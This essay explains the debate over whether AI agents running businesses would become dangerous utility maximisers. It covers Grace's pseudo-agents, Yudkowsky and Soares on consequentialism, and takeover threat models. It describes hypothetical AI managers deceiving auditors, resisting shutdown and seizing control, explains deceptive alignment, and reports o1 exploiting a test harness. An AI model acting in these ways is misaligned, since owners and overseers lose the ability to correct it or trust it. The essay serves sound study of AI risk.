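# Would AI systems that run businesses become dangerous maximisers, or could they act on learned roles?

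## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI agents are computer systems that work towards a goal with little human direction, adjusting each action to the results of earlier ones. Whether they could safely run a business depends on how they pursue the goals people give them, and researchers disagree about that.

A company might build an AI system more capable than any human manager and tell it to make a supermarket chain profitable. The system might do the job roughly as an excellent manager would, bargaining with suppliers, closing bad sites, cutting waste and keeping to the law. Or it might pursue profit by every effective means, which for a capable enough system could include deceiving the auditors, buying influence over regulators and stopping the owners from switching it off. The dispute is over whether a sufficiently capable system would come to act in the second way even though no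 owner would ask it to.

### The argument for catastrophe

Behind the dispute stands a three-step argument that advanced AI would end in disaster. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, wrote it out in order to list the holes she saw in it. By "superhuman" she means somewhat more capable than the most capable human. In outline, her version runs:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
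2. If the systems are goal-directed, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most of the systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from humans.

Grace gives the usual reasons for each step. For the first, goal-directed systems are worth money, so firms will want them, and training may produce them even where nobody intends it. There are also theoretical arguments that a somewhat goal-directed system will tend to become more so. For the second, most goals give a system some motive to control everything, values close to human ones might still lead to a nearly worthless future, and nobody knows how to give a powerful system one specific goal. Her example of a bad goal is close to the supermarket case. An AI whose sole objective is to "maximize company revenue" might serve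 its company well for a time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. The third step could happen quickly, through some overwhelming technology, or slowly, as the systems accumulate power and resources.

Violet Hour, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, had by May 2023 posted a narrower version that ends in human extinction. It takes for granted that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes society on something like the scale of the industrial revolution, and it attaches a rough probability to each step. That people will build goal-directed superhuman systems gets 98%. That the values of those systems would result in human extinction if realised gets 7%, and that the systems would be able to realise them gets 83%. Each figure supposes that the earlier steps hold, so the three multiply:

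0.98 × 0.07 × 0.83 ≈ 0.057, or about 6%.

Violet Hour warned readers not to take the numbers seriously, and they are one person's immediate impressions, but they still help locate the disagreement. If the first and third steps were certain, the answer would rise only to 7%. If those two steps stayed as they are and the second rose to 90%, the answer would be 73%. Someone who shares Violet Hour's view of what people will build, and of how powerful it will be, could therefore be mildly worried or close to despair, depending on the second step alone.

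*The Problem*, which makes the pessimistic case, argues that building artificial superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous. Violet Hour could accept that claim, but the 7% estimate reflects doubt that the systems people actually build would have such goals. That doubt depends largely on what "goal-directed" means. Grace objects that the term may change meaning between the first and second steps of the argument, since the market may reward one kind of goal-directedness while the disaster requires another.

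### Goals, utility and maximising

Loosely, a system is goal-directed if it tends to bring about some outcome across a range of circumstances. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to join the field, gives three examples: a thermostat pursues a temperature, a chess engine pursues checkmate many moves ahead, and a person chooses and revises goals and may pursue them for decades. According to the paper, no one has yet found a precise definition of "goal" that would let us measure an AI system's goals.

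There are partial measures. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares how well a model does at a task with how well it could do if it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual score − baseline score) ÷ (full-use score − baseline score)

The baseline is the score of a policy that makes no use of the model's abilities. If random moves in a block-stacking task earn 10 points, and the model is capable of earning 50 but earns 40, the measure is (40 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 0.75. A weak system that uses its abilities fully scores 1, so goal-directedness in this sense is closer to effort than to ability.

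However, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a behavioural definition of goal-directedness is too permissive unless carefully qualified, and that a good measure must separate being optimised towards a goal from having the capacity to reach it. One earlier measure gives a mouse in a grid without cheese a score of zero for pursuing cheese, because nothing the mouse does can affect whether it gets any. Yet most people watching the mouse search would say it wanted cheese.

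None of this yet involves maximising anything. For that the argument needs a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, so that all outcomes can stand on one scale. Where an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it can weight each number by the probability of that outcome. The result is the expected utility of the act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes as

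EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, P_A(o) is the probability of that outcome if the agent chooses act A, and the sum runs over all outcomes. According to the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total.

In this example, the supermarket AI is considering two plans and thinks strong demand next year is somewhat more likely than weak demand. For now, we assume that utility equals profit in millions.

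| Plan | Strong demand (probability 0.6) | Weak demand (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refurbish the existing shops | 6 | 4 | 3.6 + 1.6 = 5.2 |
| Open twenty new shops | 15 | −5 | 9 − 2 = 7 |

The new shops are the better choice if utility equals money, but it need not. If a loss of 5 million would bankrupt the chain, its owners might give that outcome a utility of −20. The order of the four outcomes from best to worst stays the same, but the expected utility of the new shops falls to 9 − 8 = 1, and refurbishment becomes the better choice. A utility function therefore has to record how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

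Argmax is the operation of picking, from all available options, the one with the highest score. In the table the maximum is 7, and the argmax is "open twenty new shops". A maximiser is an agent that always takes the argmax of expected utility by one fixed utility function. Its available options can include illegal ones. Suppose a third plan, a secret agreement with a rival chain to fix prices, is worth 11 on average even after the risk of fines. If the utility function counts only profit, the maximiser fixes prices. If it also puts a heavy penalty on breaking the law, the maximiser opens the shops instead. So maximising is not harmful in itself. The worry is about dangerous maximisers, whose utility functions give them reason to take control of resources at people's expense.

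The usual reason to expect many utility functions to do that is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as money, influence and continued operation. In Grace's example, one person wants all things to be red and another wants all things to be cubes. These goals seem compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but the two people become rivals for energy if either project might fail for lack of it.

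*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) more formally models an agent with arbitrary final goals as a maximiser whose utility function is drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. For example, such an agent might face a choice between an option that leads to a single outcome and one that lets it choose later among three others. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so three in four such agents will choose the second option. They would tend to want money and influence for the same reason, since both keep a great many outcomes open.

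The argument is limited because developers do not draw an AI's goals at random, and because some utility functions give little reason to grab resources. Grace mentions those that are easy to satisfy and those that concern only the near future. For example, an AI that wants a 3% margin this year and cares about nothing else has little reason to gather far more resources than it needs to reach that margin.

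### How developers make AI agents

Developers build present AI agents by first training a large neural network to predict what comes next in an enormous body of human text, rather than by starting with a utility function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) does not count the resulting model as goal-directed, because it does not prefer one outcome to another. Developers then use example answers and ratings of the model's replies to train it towards a described character, usually a helpful and honest assistant. According to the paper, goal-directedness typically comes from this kind of training. Developers next use reinforcement learning on tasks. For example, the model attempts a programming problem many times, and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. Finally, someone connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, and gives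 it written instructions.

The model receives the instruction "Make this chain profitable" only at the end of this process, as a sentence to interpret. The reward in reinforcement learning is the part of the process closest to a utility function, but it shapes the model during training, and the trained model may or may not pursue it. An agent's goals also don't always come from the people in charge of it. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to *Math for AI safety*, another AI agent, rather than a human, gave them that goal.

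### Three claims to keep apart

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating three claims as one: that an AI has goals, that a utility function can describe its behaviour, and that it searches for the maximum of a utility function.

Whether an AI has goals may depend partly on whether describing it that way helps people predict it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called describing a system through beliefs and goals the intentional stance. *Math for AI safety* observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. By that standard, a supermarket AI that plans a price campaign and revises it when sales fall plainly has goals.

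An agent's preferences over a finite set of options need to meet only two conditions for a utility function to describe them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must be transitive, so that if it likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A. The options can then be numbered so that the agent always favours the one with the higher number. Decision theorists say that such an agent can be represented as maximising utility, even if it has never used numbers.

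Describing an agent as maximising expected utility tells us even less if we can freely choose what counts as an outcome. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with a creature that just twitches on the ground. If the function assigns a 1 whenever the creature does what it in fact does, the creature maximises utility perfectly, but this does not help us predict what it will do next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from several philosophers. An agent that can be described as maximising expected utility can also be described as failing to maximise it, so the fact that the first description fits does not show that the agent really has that utility function.

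Saying that an AI searches for a maximum is a claim about how it works. The system generates options, scores them, and picks the highest-scoring one, even if its makers never thought of it.

An old-fashioned stock-control program shows how the three differ. It reorders milk when fewer than forty cartons remain and marks down bread at six in the evening. It helps the shop make money on most days, so it is goal-directed in the loose sense. A theorist could also write a utility function that fits everything it does. Yet the program doesn't search for anything, and it could never produce a plan to bribe a food inspector. An AI system's planning is evidence that it has goals, but a proof that some utility function fits its choices is evidence of very little by itself. If the second step of the catastrophe argument is to rest on maximising, it needs an agent that actually seeks the highest possible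 score on one fixed scale, and whose options include deceiving people and taking things from them.

### The positions

Hardly anyone in the debate denies that an AI running a supermarket would have goals. Grace thinks that AI systems could plan, forecast and run businesses without maximising any utility function. But the account of agency given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, implies that a system good enough at such work would come to steer the world towards outcomes, whatever stood in the way. Violet Hour suggests that an AI could act on a schema, a learned pattern such as "be a good business professional", without searching for whatever scores highest on it. One reply to Violet Hour is that whether AIs would be maximisers matters less than it seems, because humans are not dangerous maximisers and have still wiped out many species.

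## Grace's case: AI that pursues business goals without maximising

Grace applies her doubt about the word "goal-directed" to each of the three forces that might produce goal-directed systems: demand from firms, training and coherence arguments. (According to a coherence argument, an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes end up worse off by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.) A firm may only want a system that keeps the shelves full without detailed instructions, and training may only produce habits that usually turn out well. But the second step of the catastrophe argument depends on what she calls "a zealous drive to control the universe".

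### Pseudo-agents

Utility maximisation does supply such a drive for many utility functions, because of instrumental convergence. But Grace denies that pursuing a goal always means pursuing whatever would help to achieve it. A system can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances and still pass up an effective opportunity to do so, because it need not judge every option by the same standard. A maximiser judges options consistently by definition, but Grace writes that such consistency is "not a law of physical systems".

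Grace calls machines that push towards a goal without being maximisers pseudo-agents. Perfect maximising takes more computation than any physical thing could carry out, so everything with goals, including people, is at best a pseudo-agent. But some pseudo-agents are much closer to maximisers than others, which Grace illustrates with thermostats. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off. A better one has a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat, and a better one still also controls the windows. A system far closer to a maximiser takes every well-priced opportunity to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. It upgrades your house, buys research, influences your culture and builds a vast mining empire.

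Grace thinks humans might not be very far along this range, yet already seem enough like maximisers to be alarming. So the reassuring part of her case concerns what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which are less like maximisers than we are. They make some outcome much more likely without searching for novel ways to reach it and without altering themselves to pursue it more consistently. (She suspects that these are separate qualities, and that a single scale running from thermostat to mining empire hides the difference.)

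Her example is a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises its hands to its waist. The rules set how each part of the robot moves next in every state it could be in, and the designers pick them so that the house usually ends up tidy. The robot doesn't work out which movements would make the house tidiest, so we shouldn't expect it to find a strange new way of keeping the house tidy, such as locking the children out.

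This robot also has nothing pushing it to become more coherent. A coherence argument can show that an agent has a reason to change, but the reason has no effect unless something in the agent can notice what it loses by being inconsistent and act on it. The robot has no rule that leads it to examine its own rules, so its inconsistencies remain. Grace allows an exception for a design whose reflexes already direct its thoughts towards changing itself. Even then, she isn't sure the changes would lead to a sensible utility function, since an agent that corrects an inconsistent ranking of fruit may end up with one that is just as inconsistent.

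The robot shows that useful weak pseudo-agents are possible, but Grace says we shouldn't expect it to reach its goal reliably in novel circumstances. A supermarket chain faces novel circumstances all the time, such as a rival opening across the road or a failed harvest. Nobody could write enough reflexes in advance to cover all of these, so a system that copes has to plan by working out what each possible response would lead to, and planning is how an agent finds strange new routes to its goal.

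### The Walmart story

Grace ends each objection in her essay by sketching what the world might look like if the objection is right. In this sketch, AI systems have proliferated and have many different goals, such as making money in the stock market, making films, directing traffic optimally, winning an election for the Democratic party or making Walmart maximally profitable. They have no perceptible desire to optimise the universe for these ends. The Walmart system is "behaving like someone who is trying to make Walmart profitable", so it makes strategic plans, thinks about its comparative advantage and forecasts how the business will develop. It does not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its designers did not give it that pattern of behaviour. The world looks rather like the present one. It is hard to tell what anyone's utility function is, and although the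 AI systems often seem to be trying to do things, they rarely do anything shocking.

The Walmart system is far more capable than the tidying robot, and it is safe because it does what a person in the job would do. The essay doesn't explain why a system that can plan would keep acting this way when acting differently would earn more. Grace wrote in 2022 that she didn't know what training naturally produces. She guessed that the systems of the time were closer to the reflex robot, and added that they weren't the concern.

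She came closer to an explanation the following year in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She said that a system that copies human behaviour should behave roughly as humans do. If you ask it to make an appointment, it looks at your calendar and tries to call the right person. That is goal-directed enough to be worth paying for, but it isn't clear that the system is maximising anything. One of the hosts contrasted telling an AI to maximise the number of paperclips with telling it to act like a really smart chief executive of a paperclip company. Grace thought this was a good example, but described how it could still go very badly. Real chief executives sometimes think about how to maximise the number of paperclips, and people try to make their own thinking more goal-directed. A faithful copy of an executive would do both, although she noted that humans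 don't seem to be getting more goal-directed very quickly.

### What buyers would pay for

Grace's main reason to expect restrained systems is economic. Firms value goal-directedness because it saves them from working out the strategy themselves. Someone using a tool has to decide what the objective requires and ask for each part, whereas someone using a goal-directed system only has to state the objective. A weak pseudo-agent saves some of this labour, though Grace accepts that a maximiser would save more. But the catastrophe argument depends on maximisers being very hard to direct without great destruction. If they are, she argues, buyers who can't specify exactly what they want will also have smaller versions of the same problem. She therefore expects buyers to stop well short of maximising, at the point where the harm from side effects would outweigh the benefit of extra agency.

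As minor evidence, she observes that employers would often rather have staff who predictably follow rules than staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways. Her 2023 talk *Will AI end everything?* gives the example of a wedding planner, whom you want to choose the flowers and the music, but not to fix your family's problems in order to improve the seating arrangement. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 reference page of which Grace is the main author, makes the same point about horses. An ordinary horse is weakly agentic, and is plausibly worth much more to its owner than one that zealously optimised for something. The essay also argues that even a perfectly well-behaved AI is worth less to a buyer who can't check that it is well behaved.

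One reader of the talk replied that the wedding example is misleading. Most planners would be bad at handling family affairs, which is why we don't want them to meddle. If you knew that your planner was also excellent with money and families, you would probably give them a broader task, such as "just make my life better". Grace had partly allowed for this, saying that things might be different if planners were known to be very good at such work. The comparison with staff also gets weaker for more senior roles, and she said in the podcast that it was easier to apply to someone who isn't the head of the company. A cashier has a narrow role, but an AI that runs the whole chain has the job of finding new ways to make money, so it can search very widely without stepping outside its role.

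The buyers' argument also depends on who suffers when an AI goes too far. Suppose a supermarket chain can choose between two AI managers. The zealous one earns more, partly by misleading shoppers and squeezing suppliers, but now and then it does something that the owners regret. The figures are invented, in millions a year:

| AI manager | Profit before damage | Damage to the chain | Damage to others | Worth to the owners | Worth to everyone |
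|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Zealous | 15 | 3 | 8 | 12 | 4 |

The owners will buy the zealous manager, even though everyone taken together would be better off with the restrained one. If the damage to the chain were 6 instead of 3, the zealous manager would be worth only 9 to the owners and they would choose the restrained one. So the disincentive applies to harms that fall on the buyer, such as a botched contract or the loss of a good supplier. Harm to shoppers and suppliers deters the buyer only when it brings them fines, lawsuits or bad publicity. Grace accepts that some of the side effects fall on others, so she expects the market to favour more agency than would be best for society, but she sees no reason to think it would favour a very high degree.

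The timing of the damage also matters. Suppose the damage to the chain comes all at once, as a loss of 15 million in the fifth year. It still averages 3 million a year, but for four years the owners, and rival chains deciding which manager to buy, see annual profits of 15 million rather than 10 million. In her talk, Grace gave this kind of delay as a reason why people might want AI systems that turn out to have bad goals, since the harm won't fall on the person who deploys the system unless it comes very fast.

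She also described a harder case, known as deceptive alignment. Whatever its values, a system might behave well only because it understands that people will keep running it as long as it does what they want. Its buyer would have no bad experiences to learn from. General distrust of AI might still deter some buyers, but it would also deter them from buying trustworthy systems.

The buyers' argument therefore rules out AI managers that overreach in clumsy, visible ways fairly well, but it rules out the patient, capable ones that the catastrophe argument is about much less effectively. Grace and her co-authors set out a strong form of the case for risk on the AI Impacts page, which includes the claim that safer systems are not guaranteed to be cheaper or more profitable, and are more likely to be the opposite.

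### Short horizons and the cost of seizing control

Two of Grace's other objections would still apply if the AI systems were maximisers. One is that a system has reason to remake the world only if it cares enough about the distant future. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game, for example, shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in playing better chess. People have goals for years ahead but rarely for a century ahead, so Grace thinks there may be limited money to be made from training AI to have very long-term goals. She is unsure whether training on short tasks would produce such goals anyway.

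An obvious objection, which Grace raised in the talk, is that systems with long-term goals will be the ones still around in fifty years, accruing resources. When the hosts of Hear This Idea raised it with her, she agreed that this selection effect exists but doubted that it would outweigh everything else, because humans still largely decide what gets created. Animals with long-term goals might be better at surviving, but people have bred huge numbers of animals for food, including cows, which don't have very long-term goals. This answer holds only as long as humans decide which systems get created. An AI with short-term goals could also do a good deal of harm, for example by falsifying this year's accounts because they are all it cares about.

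Grace also argues that taking over the universe would require so much effort and so many resources that the idea is laughable for nearly every human goal. If it took no effort or resources, it would help with almost any goal, including her own hope for some good romance. She said in the talk that if she were smarter and more strategic, she would find a more efficient way to get a green card, and it wouldn't look any more like world domination. She agrees that takeover would probably be easier for an AI than for her, but asks whether it would be so much easier that it becomes the best plan.

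Grace sketches a world in which this objection holds. Superintelligent systems often achieve their goals fairly well, in ways that are "somewhat contrary to ideal human thriving, but not lethal". Some of them try to maximise Amazon's market share while staying broadly within the law. Everyone buys a huge amount from Amazon, and people often wonder if it is too much. Trying to murder all humans never seems like the best strategy.

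Unlike the Walmart system, the Amazon systems really are trying to maximise something, and the cost of takeover is what restrains them. For example, suppose one of them cares only about market share and could reach 60% by ordinary trading. A successful takeover would give it 100%, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. If p is the chance of success, takeover is the better plan only when

p × 100 > 60, or p > 0.6.

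Those odds are poor for an AI system considering conquest, partly because market share can't go above 100%. If the system instead wanted as much of something as possible, and conquest would bring a thousand times what trading could, it would gamble on any chance of success better than one in a thousand. That chance would also rise as AI systems became more capable, so the protection is weakest for the highly capable systems that the catastrophe argument is about.

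The story also depends on why the systems stay "within broad legality". Systems that respect the law for its own sake are not pure maximisers of market share, but systems that obey it to avoid punishment will obey it less as they get better at not getting caught. The AI Impacts page imagines a revenue-seeking AI of the second kind, with no regard for ethics beyond "laws that are still too expensive to break".

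### The comparison with corporations

Grace's last objection is that the argument for AI doom would also imply that corporations are an existential threat. She rewrites the argument with corporations in place of AI systems. Corporations are likely to be goal-directed, because that is profitable. Their goals differ from human goals, and nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones. They can also do far more than any individual. In the podcast she added that a corporation can draw on much more thinking than one person can, and can often find the best person in it for a particular task. By the argument's logic, corporations should be about to take the future away from us. They do seek power and cause real problems, but we don't generally think those problems threaten human existence.

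Something about corporations must therefore make them safer than the argument implies. Grace considers three possibilities: they are made of humans, who can restrain them somewhat; they are not smart enough; and they are not coherent enough. She argues that anyone who relies on such a difference must add it to the argument about AI and show that AI systems really do differ from corporations in that way.

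A manager who wants to bribe a food inspector needs an accountant to move the money and colleagues to keep quiet, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. If AI systems take over these employees' jobs, the owners can no longer count on that check.

Intelligence is a less straightforward difference between AI and corporations. The catastrophe argument is about AI that is more capable than the most capable person, and large corporations already are at many tasks. A pessimist who relies on intelligence therefore has to expect AI that outperforms whole organisations. Appealing to coherence instead raises the question of pseudo-agents again. A corporation's departments and managers want different things, and if that is what makes corporations safe, AI will be more dangerous only if it is closer to being a maximiser, which Grace doubts.

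In the podcast she also mentioned the answer that corporations are taking over the world and destroying humanity, but very slowly. In that case AI would speed up the process, because corporations could buy a lot of cheap thinking and use it to find loopholes. Someone who accepts this answer would not find the comparison reassuring.

### Grace's conclusion, and what she has written since

At the end of the essay, before she had reviewed other people's arguments, Grace guessed that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly that "existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern". But she did not see how anyone would come to think it was "overwhelmingly likely".

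A few months later she told van der Merwe and Stafforini, who write the newsletter *Future Matters*, that she didn't think she had heard a decisive argument on any of the points. She felt that one pretty important point was how close AI systems would get to human values, which is separate from whether they would be maximisers. When she summarised the case for risk in the same conversation, she said that AI would probably be at least as goal-directed as a human. If that is right, not all AI systems will be weak pseudo-agents.

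In the 2023 talk she put the overall probability of doom at 19%, but warned that she had made up many of the numbers behind it. She told Hear This Idea that her estimate might have risen since then, partly because of the COVID pandemic. In the abstract she would have expected everyone to be wearing good masks by the second day, but most people never did. That response also counts against the buyers' argument, which depends on people recognising a risk and paying to avoid it.

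Grace is more worried in her recent posts. In one of the hopeful sketches in her 2022 essay, demand went mostly to systems like GPT and DALL-E, which turned an input into an output without trying to bring anything about. That sketch now looks much less plausible. In *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026), she writes that people are scrambling to turn AI into agents, and that this makes sense because an agent is worth a lot more than a bundle of tools that a human has to wield. The following month, in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (2026), she recommended a podcast by the journalist Ben Bradford as a version of "my case for AI x-risk".

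Grace's current case doesn't depend on AI being a maximiser. In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, Grace (2026) argues that people will make AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that "do what they want", and fail to make those agents want the right things. She calls an AI that kills everyone and controls the world "a pretty wild corner case". Even if it never appears, she expects ruin by more traditional methods, as AI outcompetes people for jobs, investment income and political influence. This could happen gradually in a world much like her Walmart story, with each system behaving roughly as a skilled person would.

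A LessWrong reader of *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* objected that total unemployment wouldn't literally kill everybody. Even if one person controlled all the AI systems that did the jobs, that person and their family would still have food and consumer goods. The essay's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that AI agents will have agendas of their own. Grace doesn't withdraw the 2022 account of pseudo-agents in either this essay or the one on agents, and a system that acted like someone trying to make Walmart profitable, on Walmart's behalf, might have no agenda of its own.

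## Yudkowsky's case: success at hard tasks requires steering towards outcomes

Grace's Walmart system plans like a good strategist and still behaves like an ordinary person in the job. Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of agency gives a reason to doubt that more capable AI systems would still do both. In his view, a system that is good enough at a hard job has to be good at getting round obstacles, which may include its owners.

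Yudkowsky explained this at length in September 2021, during a two-day online chat with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who is more hopeful than he is. They argued about how hard it would be to make AI safe. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moderated the chat and later wrote his own summary. Yudkowsky asked readers not to call anything in the chat his "main argument", because he had chosen his points to answer Ngo's doubts.

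### Deep and shallow problem-solving

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could do some reasoning without seeming to pursue any goal. Ngo took this as a sign that AI might come to understand the world better than people do while being much less agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 had memorised a huge number of shallow patterns, which work on problems like those in the training data but fail a little way outside them. Deep patterns work on problems that look nothing alike. For example, the abilities our ancestors evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting one another later let people build nuclear power plants. Yudkowsky suspected that making models like GPT-3 bigger would not be enough to produce general intelligence.

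Yudkowsky expects AI systems to learn deep patterns in training because a hard problem contains many smaller problems. Running a supermarket chain, for example, involves forecasting demand, bargaining, scheduling lorries and reading contracts. He thinks a system would usually learn overlapping patterns that help with all of these tasks before it learned a separate trick for each. Those patterns would also work for things nobody trained the system to do, just as a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. By the same reasoning, an AI that has learned to find the weak points in a supplier's position could find them in a regulator's or its owners'.

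Ngo imagined an AI that proves theorems far beyond human ability but has no goals about the real world. Yudkowsky granted that this might be possible, perhaps by combining shallow patterns with a very deep search, but said that profitable tasks seemed much more problematic. Ngo's example of a job unlike mathematics was being a chief executive, which requires motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods. So the theorem prover, the safest case they found, gives little reason to expect that an AI running a company would be safe.

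They also disagreed about what lies between the two kinds of problem-solving. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo describes a continuous spectrum from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argues that to memorise more and more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, so it gradually builds a model of the world. He admits that he was closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so his view gets less credit for fitting them. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expressed a similar view when he and Yudkowsky discussed the 2021 debate. Shah expects AI systems' rules of thumb to become less shallow gradually, and thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change.

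If Ngo and Shah are right, AI managers would probably show dangerous habits in a mild form first, and owners would have a chance to notice. Soares instead expects a "phase shift" when systems start to make much deeper plans. In that case, we might learn little about later AI shop managers from years of good behaviour by earlier ones.

### Why the plan itself might be dangerous

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions by their results, which he describes as a search for actions whose predicted results score highly. This meaning is different from the moral theory of the same name.

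An animal can do something similar without calculating every step. When a cat fails to catch a mouse, the failure adjusts parts of its brain, and those parts later work together to catch mice in many different places. Yudkowsky calls the cat a "baby consequentialist" because it reaches much the same outcome when its surroundings change.

Yudkowsky and Ngo agreed that fixed rules, like those of Grace's tidying robot, can't replace this kind of search in a complicated world. They disagreed about whether a system that searches well enough to cope with such a world must also be dangerous.

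Yudkowsky thinks the danger comes from the strength of the search for ways to reach an outcome, whatever carries it out. He suggests thinking of a paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine that produces whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind and no feelings about paperclips. But if killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, it will produce the outputs that kill them. Whether killing them would help depends on the world rather than on the machine's psychology.

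Ngo then described a planner that seems much safer. It takes a hypothetical situation and a goal, and writes a plan but doesn't carry it out. Ngo argued that such a system reasons about consequences without trying to bring any about. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that the planner might be somewhat less dangerous. But someone only has to give it the real situation instead, and its plans then apply to the real world.

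Soares illustrated the point with a plan for founding a technology company that makes its founder rich almost every time, whatever competitors do. To work that reliably, the plan must include ways to notice and correct problems, perhaps including superhumanly good methods of finding rivals' weaknesses and putting pressure on them. Such a plan would be alarming no matter who or what produced it.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the forum writer Veedrac, illustrates this with a story. Someone asks a language model that has no goals of its own how to get a lot of paperclips. A very good answer includes a program that repeatedly queries the model for the next step, so the person creates an agent by running it.

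Ngo suggested having the AI give only a short, high-level description of its plan. Yudkowsky answered that he could easily write a safe program that does this by printing "Hey Richard, go save the world!" A plan is valuable because someone had to work out the hard parts, and he thinks the danger comes from the same work. Shah still sees some protection in having people carry out the plan. It could then cause a catastrophe only if it were too complicated for them to realise where it leads, so the AI would have to be more capable before it became a threat.

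A supermarket's board would reject a plan that involved lying to the auditors, but it might miss a clause in a 300-page contract that gave the AI control of a supplier. Soares has also argued that the world is too chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance. Even in chess, nobody can list the right reply to every possible sequence of moves before the game starts. A board that wants good advice would therefore have to keep consulting the AI as events unfold, and approve many small steps without knowing where they lead.

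### Wanting, as seen from outside

Soares applied this way of thinking to ordinary long projects in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). At the time, AI systems were poor at tasks such as large, novel engineering projects, and didn't seem to want much either. Soares claims that these are more or less the same fact. He says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

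Suppose the owners of a supermarket chain ask an AI to keep 300 shops stocked at a profit for a year. In March the lorry drivers go on strike, so the AI books rail freight and pays smaller hauliers to cover the gaps. In June a supplier sues and a court freezes the goods in one warehouse, so the AI reroutes deliveries while the lawyers negotiate. In October a rival halves its prices on bread and milk, and the AI makes up the lost margin by changing its orders and renegotiating contracts. If it had abandoned the shops to study contract law after the lawsuit, it would have failed. It succeeds because it returns to the same target after every shock, and Soares uses "wanting" to mean only this behaviour.

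In November the owners decide to switch the AI off and install a cheaper one. Soares worries that a system like this would treat the decision as another obstacle. His argument makes it plausible that the AI could get round its owners, since it has spent the year overcoming opposition from other people. Whether it would try depends on the target it keeps returning to. A human manager who had dealt with the same strike, lawsuit and price war would normally still give up control when dismissed, because running the shops was only part of what they cared about.

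Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the system's target need not be what its developers trained it to achieve. Early humans behaved as though they wanted to pass on as many genes as possible, but the invention of birth control showed that they had wanted other things, such as good food and company, that used to go with having many descendants. An AI trained to keep the shelves full might likewise return to something that usually goes with full shelves, such as good figures in the stock database.

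A critical review sharpened the essay's central idea. An investor may complain that no AI can build a company as well as Jeff Bezos, while someone worried about AI is comforted that AI systems don't try hard to achieve distant goals. Both are describing the same shortcoming, so fixing it for the investor takes away what comforted the other person. But the reviewer thought Soares had ignored some reasons for hope, including the possibility that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity.

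Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online resources. They again use "want" to describe outward behaviour. A chess program behaves as if it wants to win, because it defends its pieces and exploits mistakes whatever its opponent does. They also describe a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a server and retrieve a secret, but the server had failed to start. o1 found an opening in the system that ran the test, and used it to start the server with a command that printed the secret. They argue that if training rewards success on hard problems, it strengthens whatever made the AI keep going.

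The test shows persistence, but o1 sought the secret because that was its assigned task. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had raised this kind of doubt in a comment on Soares's 2023 essay. He thought the argument switched between two meanings of "want". A system might want X only in the sense that, when you ask for X, it finds good ways of getting X and adapts them to obstacles. In that case you can change what it wants by asking for something else. The usual arguments for catastrophe depend on a second sense, in which the system wants something that people cannot control or test for. In Christiano's picture, the supermarket AI could deal with the strike, the lawsuit and the price war, and then use the same skill to hand over to its replacement.

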